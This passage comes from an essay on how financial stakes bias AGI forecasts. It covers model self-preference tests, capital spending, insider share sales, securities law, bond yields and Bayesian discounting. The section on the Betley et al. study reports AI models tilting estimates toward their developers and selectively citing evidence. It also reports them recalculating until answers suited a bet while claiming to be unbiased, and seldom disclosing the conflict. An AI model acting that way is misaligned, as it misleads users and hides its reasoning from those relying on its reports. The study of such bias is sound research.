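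The perverse effects of disclosure do not make secrecy better in general. Hagendorff and Meding, who found almost no conflict-of-interest statements in machine-learning papers, discuss these effects and still want researchers to disclose their conflicts.

### Changing one company name

People now also ask AI systems for forecasts. A chatbot owns no shares, but its developer has a stake in what users believe. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) tested whether models favour the companies that made them in *Value Leakage*. This is much easier to test on a model than on a person, because researchers can ask a model the same question thousands of times and change only one detail.

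The first question is how likely the "AI bubble" is to burst within five years. The user names one company (Anthropic, Meta, Google, DeepSeek, OpenAI or xAI) that he is thinking of investing in because he hopes it will reach AGI first. A bursting bubble would threaten all of them, so the name shouldn't affect the answer much. A model biased towards its own developer would give a lower probability when the user names that developer.

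The second question quotes a post by the AI critic Gary Marcus, who argues that large language models won't lead to AGI. The post tags one of the six companies in passing. The user then asks for the probability that these models will lead to AGI by 2035 or within the next decade. Here a higher probability favours the developer, whose business depends on language models.

Betley and colleagues wrote three versions of each question and collected 1,000 answers for every combination of model, version and company. Each model also answered versions that named no company, which brought the total to 21,000 answers per question. The next table shows how much the average probability changed when the user named the model's own developer instead of another company.

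| Model and developer | AI bubble bursts | Language models lead to AGI | Favours its developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic | −3.2 points | +2.8 points | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic | −6.5 points | +3.2 points | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic | −2.3 points | +0.8 points | Yes, but barely on AGI |
| GPT-5.5, OpenAI | +0.1 points | −0.2 points | No |
| GPT-5.4, OpenAI | −0.1 points | −0.3 points | No |
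| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google | +1.2 points | −3.9 points | No; leans against Google |

The Claude models slightly favoured Anthropic, the GPT models showed no overall preference for OpenAI, and Gemini leaned slightly against Google. When the user named other companies, Claude Opus 4.8 gave median probabilities of 50% that the bubble would burst and 25% that language models would lead to AGI.

The smallest differences deserve little weight, because rewording the question could produce shifts of about the same size. On the bubble question, GPT-5.5's estimate rose by 1.0 point in one version when the user named OpenAI and fell by 0.7 points in another. Both changes were statistically significant, but they nearly cancelled out. Gemini's shift against Google on the AGI question came mainly from one casually worded version, where it reached 9.7 points. Answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 shifted in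 Anthropic's favour in all three versions of both questions, which makes their results harder to dismiss as an effect of wording.

The first question allows an innocent explanation, because a model might think the user is asking whether Anthropic in particular would survive a crash, which would make Anthropic's prospects relevant. The AGI question rules this out because it asks about success by any company.

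### How often the models disclosed the bias

Many AI models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Betley and colleagues checked whether this reasoning mentioned a conflict of interest. A single answer cannot show bias, because a model that gives a 45% chance of a crash might have given the same figure for any company. The researchers therefore estimated how many answers must have been biased to explain the overall shift.

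For example, suppose that half of a model's answers would favour its developer by chance, but 70 out of 100 do when the user names that developer. The formula gives (0.7 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.4, so 40 of the 100 answers were biased. The other 60 split evenly, so 30 of the 70 favourable answers were due to chance and 40 to bias. If 25 of the 70 mentioned a conflict of interest, at least 15 biased answers did not mention it. The real analysis counted disclosures in the way most generous to the model, so its estimates of hidden bias are minimums.

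On the bubble question, the Claude models often mentioned that Anthropic had made them but rarely said that this had affected the estimate. No model acknowledged bias in more than 3.2% of the reasoning texts that the researchers classified. In one answer, Claude Opus 4.8 told the user to apply "appropriate skepticism" because Anthropic had made it, said it would try to be neutral, and estimated a 45% chance of a crash. The models hardly ever mentioned a conflict of interest on the AGI question.

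Companies usually publish only summaries of a model's reasoning, but Betley and colleagues also examined the full text for Claude Opus 4.8. On the bubble question, 39.1% of the full texts included a claim to be giving an honest or unbiased estimate, compared with 24.7% of the summaries.

Users who are warned that a model may be biased still don't know how far to adjust its number. Betley and colleagues didn't test how users respond to such warnings. If users respond as the estimators did to the notes about coin jars, they will adjust too little.

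### Selective evidence and repeated calculation

As in the lawsuit experiments, two other tests in the same study found bias in how the models handled evidence. In one, a user with an interesting job had an offer of better-paid but duller work, and asked for research papers on how much interesting work matters. A well-known paper on how employees can reshape dull jobs appeared in 50% of Claude Fable 5's answers when the offer came from Anthropic, but in only 15% when the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic. Fable 5 also described the paper in terms more favourable to accepting the offer when Anthropic had made it. It mentioned a conflict of interest in about 55% of its answers about an offer from Anthropic, while the other models almost never mentioned one.

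In the other test, the user asked for quantities that nobody knows, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user added that an estimate on one side of a threshold would send money to a good cause, and an estimate on the other side to a bad one. Betley and colleagues set the threshold at the model's median answer when no money was at stake, so about half of its estimates should have fallen on each side. For Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, about 90% fell on the side that helped the good cause.

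Claude models often recalculated until their estimate fell on the side of the bet that suited them, while writing that they were ignoring the bet. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 began at 54 million spots and ended at 36 million, just below the 40 million threshold. Betley and colleagues suggest that models may stop sooner when an early estimate already suits them. A person who checks unwelcome results harder than welcome ones would produce the same pattern without consciously lying. It isn't clear whether the models lack the self-knowledge to notice what they are doing or notice it and hide it.

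### Limits of the comparison between models

Betley and colleagues warn against using these results to rank models. They developed most of the tests on Claude models and chose tasks partly because those models showed bias, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to Claude. A model might also score well because it has no preference for its developer rather than because it is better at keeping its preferences out of its answers.

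GPT models showed bias in at least one test, in which AI agents chose the best of four answers to the same question. A single model had written all four, but the file attributed them to different models. On everyday questions, OpenAI's Codex agent preferred answers labelled as coming from GPT-4o to those labelled as Claude 3 Opus, and Anthropic's Claude Code did the reverse. On mathematical proofs, Claude Code still preferred the Claude label, but Codex treated the two equally. Both agents became unbiased when instructed to load the questions and answers without the labels.

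Betley and colleagues suggest, only as a hypothesis, that training might explain some of the difference between companies. Anthropic trains Claude on a document it calls a constitution, which discusses the company's mission and says that Claude is central to its commercial success. The document also says that Claude shouldn't privilege Anthropic's interests when it helps users, so the researchers think the bias is probably unintended. OpenAI's equivalent document forbids its models to treat the company's revenue as a goal in itself. All the models in the table predate GPT-6 Astra, and the study generally found less bias in more recent models.

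### From students to chief executives

The experiments on people show that a role can change a sincere prediction within an hour, even when the stakes are a few dollars or nothing. They don't show whether a fortune would change it much more, because Babcock and Spamann's experiments didn't compare small stakes with large ones. If the role matters more than the money, the effect may stop growing at fairly small stakes. That could also help explain why surveys find little difference between industry researchers and academics, while chief executives give much earlier dates. Many researchers at AI companies own shares, but few regularly have to defend an early AGI date in public.

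Executives also chose their side, whereas the students were assigned theirs at random. Spamann notes that actual lawyers' predictions favor their clients too, but this may be partly because lawyers choose cases they believe in. Founders likewise start AI companies because they already expect AGI soon. Random assignment removes this selection, so the gap between executives and other forecasters could be larger than the experiments suggest, even if the role itself has the same effect.

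Large stakes can also encourage accuracy. A chief executive who orders data centres for an AGI that arrives ten years late may lose billions of dollars, whereas a student who misjudged the award lost a $1 bonus. The debaters remained biased when the reward for accuracy rose tenfold, but the larger reward was still modest. We can't tell from these experiments whether the risk of losing billions would make someone examine the evidence more fairly.

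Babcock and colleagues doubt that people learn quickly from their mistaken predictions, because a litigant who loses can blame an unfair judge instead of his own prediction, and it would take many such losses to change his mind. Executives have even less chance to learn from failed AGI forecasts, because the predicted dates are years away and AGI is loosely defined.

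## Spending, share sales and securities filings as evidence of belief

Economists often infer beliefs from costly choices instead of from interviews. A company that orders a data centre, for example, may lose billions if the customers don't come. The approach seems well suited to AGI forecasters, because a chief executive who predicts AGI on a podcast loses nothing that day if he privately doubts it.

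An act is evidence of a belief only if people without that belief would be less likely to do it. Buying flood insurance suggests that a homeowner fears floods, unless her mortgage lender requires it. Costly acts can help expose strategic bias, but they do little to expose motivated belief, because that belief is sincere.

### Capital expenditure as a forecast

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion on capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the whole year, up from the about $640 billion they planned in January. Amazon alone plans $220 billion. Microsoft cut its figure by $5 billion in October, but only because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Some of the total pays for things other than AI, such as Amazon's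 warehouses, but AI accounts for most of the recent growth.

Sarma and colleagues call such investment an implicit forecast of transformative AI, and they note that investment in earlier AI booms was far smaller. The most ambitious project of the 1980s boom, a knowledge base called Cyc, received roughly $500 million over a decade, an amount the four companies now spend in under six hours.

The spending reflects a forecast of demand for computing. An example with invented but realistic figures can illustrate how much demand. A data centre costs $50 billion, and its owner wants a return of 10% a year.

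| Item | Cost | Revenue needed each year |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, servers and networks, replaced after 5 years | $35 billion | $9.2 billion |
| Buildings and power equipment, replaced after 20 years | $15 billion | $1.8 billion |
| Electricity, staff and maintenance | Paid yearly | $1.0 billion |
| Total | $50 billion | $12.0 billion |

An AI developer that rents the whole site for $12 billion must earn enough from its customers to cover the rent and its other costs. Computing and infrastructure took 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to 虎嗅网's *Anthropic 首次公开招股书* (2026). At that ratio, the developer needs sales of $25 billion a year. It could get them by charging 100 million office workers about $21 a month each. A good assistant that still needs a person to direct and check it might be worth that, so the data centre can pay for itself without AGI.

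The same arithmetic shows that the companies do expect a lot. A year's capital expenditure of $730 billion would pay for nearly fifteen such sites, which would need about $175 billion a year in rent. If AI developers paid all of it, they would need about $365 billion in annual sales. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*), or about $67 billion at an annual rate. Together with OpenAI's roughly $50 billion, that is less than a third of the required amount, and these are the two largest developers. The cloud companies have other customers and their own uses for the chips, so the real gap is smaller.

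Five years of spending at this rate would raise the required sales to about $1.8 trillion a year. That is only around 3% of what the world's workers earn, which I put very roughly at $60 trillion. AI that made workers moderately more productive could be worth $1.8 trillion a year.

The revenue the data centre needs in its first year depends on how fast chips lose their value. If the rent for a chip falls by 20% a year as better ones appear, the data centre must bring in about $16 billion that year instead of $12 billion, so its owner needs customers soon. Capital expenditure is therefore fairly good evidence of what companies expect over the next five years, but very poor evidence of whether they expect AGI in 2030 or 2045.

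Present demand explains much of the spending, because a cloud company with paying customers waiting has a reason to add capacity whatever its chief executive thinks about AGI. *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars* (Miller, 2026) reports strong cloud growth at both companies, and *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) describes the same combination of hot demand and "monstrous" spending.

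### Spending out of fear

Sarma and colleagues, writing for RAND in April 2026, raised three objections to treating investment as a forecast. The companies that invest most often make the boldest predictions too, so their spending doesn't independently confirm those predictions. Rivalry can also drive spending. And a few very rich companies may be investing heavily in AI partly because they have few other attractive investments.

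The objection about rivalry is the most damaging, because a company can rationally spend heavily on something it thinks unlikely. Suppose a company puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at 10%. If it builds data centres and the technology doesn't arrive, it wastes $100 billion, but if it doesn't build and the technology does arrive, it loses $2 trillion in value to a competitor. Building has an expected cost of $90 billion and avoids an expected loss of $200 billion, so the company builds. An outsider who took the data centres as a sign that the company expects transformative AI within five years would be wrong.

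Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reasoned in much this way in September 2025, when he said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be unfortunate but that being too slow was the greater risk. His argument works even for someone unsure when AGI will arrive, as long as they take the possibility seriously. At a 1% chance, the avoided loss in the example falls to $20 billion and building no longer makes sense. Heavy spending is therefore decent evidence that executives consider AGI a real possibility.

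### Chip vendors that invest in their customers

Nvidia is spending heavily too, partly on the companies that buy its chips. *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies' stock in 9 months* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Nvidia paid that sum for other companies' shares in the nine months to 25 October 2026, nearly twelve times as much as in the same months of 2025. Nvidia's finance department described the recipients as mainly frontier laboratories, infrastructure financiers and other private companies.

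That figure is money paid, and announced sums have often been larger. In September 2025 Nvidia announced a plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, but its share of OpenAI's funding round the following February was $30 billion. In November 2025 Nvidia and Microsoft said they would invest up to $10 billion and up to $5 billion, respectively, in Anthropic, which would in turn buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, as Fortune's *Nvidia blows past revenue targets and forecasts continued strong demand* (2025) reported. An investor that promises "up to" an amount can invest less if its opinion changes, so such promises are weaker evidence of belief than payments.

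Critics call these deals circular because some of the vendor's money comes back as orders for its chips. The deals can also cost the vendor much less than they appear to. According to secwatch.observer's figures, Nvidia keeps about 75 cents of each dollar of sales after production costs. If it invests $10 billion in a developer that spends all of it on Nvidia's chips, Nvidia in effect gets $10 billion of shares for the roughly $2.5 billion it costs to make the chips, before tax. It could therefore expect to profit even if it privately thought the shares were worth only $3 billion. This discount disappears when chips are scarce, because Nvidia could have sold the same chips to another customer for cash.

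Circular deals can't account for most of Nvidia's sales. Nvidia reported revenue of $96.2 billion in the quarter to July and $115.8 billion in the next, so even if every dollar it spent on shares over nine months came back as sales, that would be at most 27% of its revenue for the period. The 27% covers only share purchases. Osmonbekov reports that Nvidia has also guaranteed $118 billion of other companies' credit, including $105 billion for a single data-centre project in Ohio that will use its hardware, and has made $32 billion of commitments to smaller cloud companies.

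These guarantees cost Nvidia little unless the borrowers fail, which would probably happen in the same slump that cut chip sales and the value of Nvidia's shareholdings. James Kisner, an analyst whom Osmonbekov interviewed, describes the company as "double exposed". A board that expected the boom to end soon would be reckless to accept that risk. The guarantees are therefore better evidence of confidence than the share purchases, though again the confidence is in demand for computing. They also deepen Nvidia's conflict of interest, because they give it a larger stake in what investors believe.

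### Why insiders sell

Executives who sell shares while predicting a golden age of AI have usually set the date of the sale months earlier, though reporters often suggest that such sales show they don't believe their own predictions. US rules let company insiders adopt a written plan that fixes in advance when they will sell, or at what price, which gives them a defence against charges of trading on secret information. Since 2023, directors and senior officers have generally had to wait at least 90 days after adopting a plan before the first sale. In March 2025, Huang adopted a plan to sell up to 6 million Nvidia shares by the end of that year, less than 1% of his holding.

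Someone with most of her wealth in one company also has a good reason to sell shares even if she expects it to do very well. For example, an employee might have her entire savings in $5 million of shares in an AI developer. She thinks there is a 60% chance that they will triple and a 40% chance that they will become worthless, so on average she expects a gain of 80%. The Kelly criterion is a standard rule for making wealth grow as fast as possible over many bets. Under this rule, the fraction of her wealth she should keep in the shares is the chance of winning, minus the chance of losing divided by the gain per dollar if she wins. That is 0.6 − 0.4 ÷ 2, or 40%, so she should sell $3 million of her shares.

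In October 2025, OpenAI allowed current and former employees to sell up to about $10.3 billion of shares at a valuation of $500 billion, and they sold $6.6 billion. The sale supports either a pessimistic or an optimistic reading, since employees sold billions of dollars of shares but kept billions more that they could have sold. OpenAI's valuation is now reportedly $1.25 trillion, so those who sold would have made more by waiting, but they may have sold for personal reasons, such as buying a house.

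A share sale reflects the seller's opinion of the price. Nvidia's market value passed $5 trillion in October 2025 but was down to $3.7 trillion on 18 November 2026, according to Osmonbekov. Nvidia's revenue doubled in the meantime and AI improved enormously, so someone who sold at the peak could have been right about the shares and badly wrong about the technology.

Purchases are stronger evidence than sales, because an insider who already owns too much of one company has few reasons to buy more besides thinking the shares are undervalued. In *Are Insider Trades Informative?* (2001), a study of US companies over about two decades, Josef Lakonishok and Inmoo Lee found that insiders' purchases predicted higher returns, especially at small companies, but their sales did not predict returns. Not selling can also be weak evidence. Anthropic's existing holders sold few shares in its public offering,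 but insiders normally agree not to sell for several months after such offerings.

### What companies put in writing

Statements to investors cost companies less than data centres do, but they are riskier than interviews because shareholders can sue over them. Nvidia's statements to investors are much more specific about demand than about AGI. *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that in November the company raised its forecast of revenue growth for the financial year ending in January 2028 from 70% to 75%. Investors will know within fifteen months whether that forecast was right. Nvidia's forecast of $130 billion for the current quarter assumes no sales of data-centre computing to China, which is a cautious assumption for a company with an interest in raising expectations.

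In August, Huang told analysts that AI had achieved AGI "for many tasks", but his written statement in Nvidia's results that day did not mention AGI. He based the written case for buying the shares on orders instead, saying that demand was accelerating and that "compute is revenue".

The gap between public statements and filings is wider at SpaceX, which owns xAI. Wang (2026) reported for Reuters that a filing SpaceX made before selling shares to the public was far more cautious than Musk's recent speeches. In it, the company warned that its plans for AI data centres in space relied on unproven technology and might never become commercially viable. Lawyers who want to prevent lawsuits have as much reason to lean towards pessimism as Musk has to lean towards optimism, so the difference doesn't show that the filing contains his real opinion and the speeches are a sales pitch.

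One of SpaceX's contracts may be better evidence of belief than its warnings. Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for space in xAI's Colossus data centres, according to a passage of the prospectus quoted in *SpaceX S-1*, a forum thread started by cachecow. If Musk was confident that xAI would soon build the smarter-than-human AI he had predicted in January, he should have valued three years' use of those chips more than a rival's rent. But he may have had chips to spare, or wanted steady income to show investors before the listing.

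Anthropic's prospectus comes closer to its leaders' public statements. According to Mowshowitz, the core of the business plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does more and more of the research that produces better AI, and the company tells investors it will lose to its rivals without it. Nolan quotes the company's statement that its models already "write a large and growing share of our code". Someone who thought AGI was decades away would be unlikely to base a company on that plan, and Anthropic can be sued over what it says in the prospectus.

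Mowshowitz also thinks the prospectus plays down the danger, because it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, as if the company wanted to sound as normal as possible. Amodei has been much blunter in interviews. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts 69,800 words of risk factors, but such long warnings are not unique to Anthropic. Those of the quantum-computing company Quantinuum ran to 50,400 words.

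Anthropic has backed the plan with computing contracts. Estimates of their total value range from over $530 billion (虎嗅网) to roughly $800 billion (Mowshowitz) and nearly $901 billion (Singh), probably because they count different obligations. Even the lowest estimate is about four times the $131 billion in cash that Anthropic held, so the contracts are a costly bet on growth.

OpenAI has not published a prospectus. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expects the company to list next year. Readers could then compare what Brockman told reporters about AGI with what the company's lawyers approve for the prospectus.

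### What the law lets executives say

US securities law punishes lies much more readily than bad forecasts. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gives companies a *safe harbour* for forward-looking statements. Shareholders can't win damages over a forecast if the company labelled it as one and added meaningful warnings about what could go wrong, or if the shareholders can't prove that the speaker knew it was false. The safe harbour covers only private lawsuits, so the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, can still bring a case.

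Congress excluded initial public offerings from this protection because buyers have no earlier record by which to judge the company. The protection also covers only companies that already report to the SEC, so OpenAI doesn't have it. A company can be liable for an important false statement in a prospectus even if nobody meant to deceive. But in a 2015 case about the pharmacy company Omnicare, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't an untrue statement just because it turns out to be wrong, although it can mislead if the company leaves out important facts about its basis.

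Courts also dismiss claims over *puffery*, which is optimism so vague that no reasonable investor would rely on it. The table applies these rules to statements about AI. The entries in the right-hand column are predictions, because a court would consider each statement in context.

| Statement | Probable treatment |
|---|---|
| A listed chip vendor predicts AGI within five years | Protected as a forecast, if it comes with proper warnings |
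| The same vendor declares that AGI has arrived | Outside the safe harbour, because it concerns the present, but likely to count as opinion or puffery if AGI is undefined |
| A developer gives a date for AGI in the prospectus for its first share sale | Outside the safe harbour; risky if the developer doesn't believe it or hides contrary evidence |
| A company claims that its software does work that people do by hand | Fraud, if the company knows better |

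The law therefore rewards executives for keeping AGI forecasts vague and hard to check. An executive who defines AGI precisely and announces that his model has achieved it gives shareholders a claim they can try to disprove, while leaving the term undefined is fairly safe. Executives whose interests have led them to believe their own forecasts are safer still, because most of these rules depend on what the speaker knew or believed.

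Enforcement has likewise focused on claims about companies' existing use of AI rather than forecasts. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle SEC charges that they had made false claims about their use of AI. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, alleging that he raised over $42 million by telling investors that AI completed customers' purchases, when overseas contractors were completing them by hand.

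In 2022 Nvidia paid $5.5 million to settle SEC charges that it had failed to tell investors how much cryptocurrency mining had contributed to its sales of gaming chips in its 2018 financial year. Nvidia neither admitted nor denied the findings. A chip vendor faces more legal risk for concealing where its current orders come from than for being wrong by twenty years about AGI, which is a reason to trust its sales figures more than its AGI forecasts.

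### Interest rates

Bond prices offer a way to test whether investors expect AI to transform the economy soon, without relying on company statements. *AGI and the EMH*, a 2023 paper by Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish, proposed this test and argued that such an expectation would make long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation) high. EMH stands for the efficient-market hypothesis, the idea that prices reflect what investors know.

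People have little reason to save now if they expect AI to make them far richer within twenty years, and even less if they expect it to kill them. In both cases they lend less and borrow more, which raises interest rates. For example, a bond might pay $1,000, adjusted for inflation, in thirty years. That money would matter little to its holder if AI had made everyone extremely rich, and would be useless if AI had killed everyone. If investors put the chance of one or the other at p, the bond loses a fraction p of its value, and its yearly return rises by about −ln(1 − p) ÷ 30.

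| Chance of explosive growth or extinction within 30 years | Rise in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 percentage points |
| 25% | 1.0 points |
| 50% | 2.3 points |
| 80% | 5.4 points |

Chow and colleagues concluded that investors didn't expect transformative AI within thirty years, because real rates on thirty-year US government bonds were about 1.5% at the time. By late 2025 the rate was around 2.5%. If AI explained the whole increase, it would correspond to about a one-in-four chance of transformative AI within thirty years. Large government deficits could explain the increase just as well, and so could the data-centre boom, since companies that borrow to build push up rates whether or not AGI follows.

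In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi tried to isolate the effect of AI by examining how bond yields moved around the releases of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields fell and stayed lower for weeks, whereas the theory predicts that they would rise if each release made investors expect transformative AI sooner. Investors may have taken the releases as a sign that extreme outcomes were less likely. However, there were few releases to study, and other economic news constantly moves bond prices.

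Caleb Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) makes low interest rates even harder to reconcile with a belief that AGI is near. In his model, people who are richer when AGI arrives control more of the AI labour that replaces human workers. This gives everyone a reason to save, but people will lend to their competitors only at high interest rates. One-year rates rise to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without the competition.

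The test detects confident, widespread belief much better than it detects serious worry. A 10% chance of extinction would move the thirty-year rate by less than half a point, too little to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations. The test also doesn't directly measure belief in AGI. If machines matched human ability but slow adoption held economic growth to 4% a year, bonds would keep most of their value. Low rates are therefore compatible with an executive's prediction of AGI by 2030 if the executive also expects offices to take decades to reorganise around it, but they fit badly with a prediction that AI will remake the economy within ten years.

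A small group of well-informed believers might also be unable to move interest rates much. The market for US government debt is worth tens of trillions of dollars, and someone who bets on higher rates may have to pay to hold the position for years before being proved right. Most of the large holders are central banks, pension funds and insurers, which buy bonds for reasons unrelated to AI and employ few people who study it. They have almost no stake in what the public believes about AGI, but they may also know very little about the subject.

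## How to adjust a forecast for the forecaster's stake

A forecaster's stake weakens testimony, which listeners accept on the speaker's word, but not arguments or data that they can check. When Jensen Huang announced in September that AGI had arrived, listeners who couldn't test the claim had to rely on his judgement and honesty, and his job at Nvidia was a reason to trust both a little less. If he had announced how many calculations a new chip performs each second, anyone with the chip could have measured it, and his job wouldn't have affected the result.

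It is a mistake to reject an argument because of who makes it, though doing so is tempting when that person profits from the conclusion. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a 165-page essay in 2024 called *Situational Awareness*, which argued that AGI could arrive far sooner than most people expected. He then started a hedge fund of the same name, based on its thesis, that invests in companies supplying the AI boom, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI fund lost most of its value*. The fund is a reason to give his current opinions less weight, but it doesn't affect whether the essay's reasoning is sound. Readers can also compare the essay's projections with two years of results.

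Most arguments contain some testimony, however. A reader who checks every number in an essay still has to trust that the author has not left out inconvenient ones. Similarly, a drug company can run an honest trial but choose the question because the answer would suit it. A reader can identify the parts of a forecast she has to take on trust and discount only those.

### A forecast with two outcomes

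How much to discount a forecast depends on how likely the forecaster would be to make it even if it were false. The *likelihood ratio* measures this as how many times more likely the forecaster is to make the forecast if it is true than if it is false. If the ratio is 1, listeners learn nothing from the forecast about whether it is true.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will reach some clearly defined milestone within five years. She then hears from an expert, who may have no stake in the forecast or may run a company that gains if people expect the milestone soon. All the figures in this example are invented.

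| Statement | Chance of hearing it if the milestone is near | Chance of hearing it if not | Likelihood ratio | Reader's new probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinterested expert says "soon" | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4 | 63% |
| Disinterested expert says "not soon" | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 10% |
| Interested expert says "soon" | 0.95 | 0.75 | 1.27 | 35% |
| Interested expert says "not soon" | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 8% |

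To find the new probability, the reader turns 30% into odds of 3 to 7 and multiplies them by the ratio. The disinterested expert's "soon" raises the odds to 12 to 7, or 63%. The interested expert would probably have said "soon" in either case, so his statement raises them only to 3.8 to 7, or 35%.

A seller's forecast that AGI will arrive soon still slightly raises the probability that it will. Some listeners treat the forecast as evidence against early arrival, but that would make sense only if the seller were more likely to say "soon" when AGI was far away than when it was near. A company close to bankruptcy might behave like that, but having something to sell isn't enough reason to assume a forecaster does.

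### Statements against interest

If the interested expert says "not soon", the reader's probability falls from 30% to 8%. The same statement from the disinterested expert would lower it only to 10%. The interested expert is more persuasive here because he rarely says "not soon", and almost never when the milestone is near.

The same adjustment applies to forecasters who gain from saying that AGI is far off. Yann LeCun's company needs investors who doubt that language models will lead to AGI. Suppose an expert in that position has a bias as strong as the chip seller's but in the opposite direction, and says "not soon" with probability 0.95 if the milestone is far off and 0.75 if it is near. Hearing "not soon" from him would lower the reader's estimate that the milestone is near only from 30% to 25%, but hearing "soon" would raise it to 68%.

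A reader has to be sure that the statement is against the speaker's interest. Suppose that three times in ten the interested expert is talking to legislators who might regulate him, and tells them "not soon" whatever he believes. A reader who doesn't know whether he was addressing legislators should lower her 30% to 23%, not to 8%. Even a small chance of a hidden motive makes the statement much weaker evidence, because its strength depended on there being no other explanation for it.

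Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, runs a nonprofit funded by donations and is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years. Sarma and colleagues note that in late 2025 he moved his own estimate for AGI from about 2027 to about 2030. This gave donors who had given because AGI seemed two years away a little less reason to give, so the change deserves some extra trust. In April 2026 he and his co-authors wrote that progress looked closer to their original scenario again. That revision suited the nonprofit better, but someone who moves his date in both directions is probably responding to evidence.

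### Several speakers

If three interested experts all say "soon" and each reached that opinion separately, the reader can multiply her odds by 1.27 three times, which raises her estimate from 30% to 47%. If the second and third are repeating the first, she can multiply only once, which raises it to 35%. Even if all were independent, it would take about six interested experts to move her estimate as much as one disinterested expert.

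Forecasters are unlikely to be completely independent. Sarma and colleagues warn that AI laboratories and the people who forecast AI share social networks and incentives, which can bias them all in the same direction. People with no stake in a forecast can also repeat the views of those who have one, as members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel did when they cited Demis Hassabis on the Millennium Prize problems.

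Some of the sources also have financial ties to each other. Nat Friedman, a technology investor, paid for the pilot of FrontierMath, a mathematics test for AI models, and was an early backer of Aschenbrenner's fund. Aschenbrenner gave $200,000 to Epoch AI, the research organisation that built FrontierMath, for another pilot test. Many AGI forecasters use Epoch AI's data. An essay, a fund and a test score that all seem to point towards rapid progress therefore come from a smaller circle of people than a reader might think, although none of this suggests that anyone skewed a result.

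Speakers who rely on different evidence add more information than speakers who hold the same job. The heads of three AI developers, for example, have all seen similar models, while a hospital manager who finds that AI can do half of her clerks' work has different evidence.

### Correcting a date

Most forecasts name a date or a range, so a yes-or-no calculation loses some of their content. If the reader's uncertainty and the forecaster's errors both follow bell curves, her best estimate after hearing the forecast is

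posterior mean = m + [τ² / (τ² + σ² + s²)] (y − β − m)

The next table defines the symbols and gives each one an invented value.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| m | Reader's estimate of the years until the milestone, before she hears the forecast | 12 |
| τ | Her uncertainty about that estimate (a standard deviation) | 6 |
| y | Years until the milestone, according to the forecaster | 3 |
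| β | Her best guess at the forecaster's bias; negative means too early | −3 |
| σ | The forecaster's typical error apart from any bias | 4 |
| s | Her uncertainty about the bias | 3 |

The reader first adjusts the forecast of three years to six, because she assumes it is probably three years too early. Her own estimate is twelve years. She moves only part of the way from twelve to six, because the forecaster also makes ordinary mistakes and she may have misjudged his bias. The fraction in square brackets is 36/61, or 0.59, so she lowers her estimate by about 3.5 years, to 8.5. If she had taken the forecast at face value, with β and s both zero, her estimate would have fallen to 5.8.

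The answer depends heavily on β. This table changes β and keeps everything else the same.

| Assumed bias | Reader's new estimate |
|---|---|
| None on average | 6.7 years |
| 1 year too early | 7.3 years |
| 3 years too early | 8.5 years |
| 6 years too early | 10.2 years |
| 9 years too early | 12.0 years |

Each extra year of assumed bias moves the reader's estimate later by about seven months. At nine years, the forecast doesn't change her estimate, because she thinks someone who says "three years" expects twelve, which was already her own estimate.

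Nobody has measured β for AGI forecasts, and the studies of analysts and drug trials can't give its size in years. Leaving the bias out amounts to assuming that it is exactly zero, so a reader who has no idea what to assume can raise s instead. If she keeps β at −3 but raises s from 3 to 10, her estimate becomes 10.6 years, and the forecast barely changes her mind.

The formula also shows why forecasts from many executives together add so little. Suppose ten executives forecast three years on average, and the reader thinks they all have the same unknown bias. Averaging reduces their ordinary errors but not the shared bias, so her estimate only falls from 8.5 to 7.4 years. A thousand executives would lower it to 7.2. If their biases were unrelated, ten would lower it to 6.4.

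A reader whose twelve-year estimate came from news stories quoting the same executives can easily count their opinions twice with this method. β corrects a date, so it can't account for a change in the definition of AGI. If an executive says that AGI is already here by a modest definition, the reader needs to replace that definition before using the formula. The bell curves are a simplification, since waiting times can't be negative and may be very long. Applying the formula to the logarithm of the number of years would handle that better, with the bias expressed as a percentage.

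### Who is disinterested?

It would be simpler to listen only to people whose β is zero, but very few of them study AI for a living.

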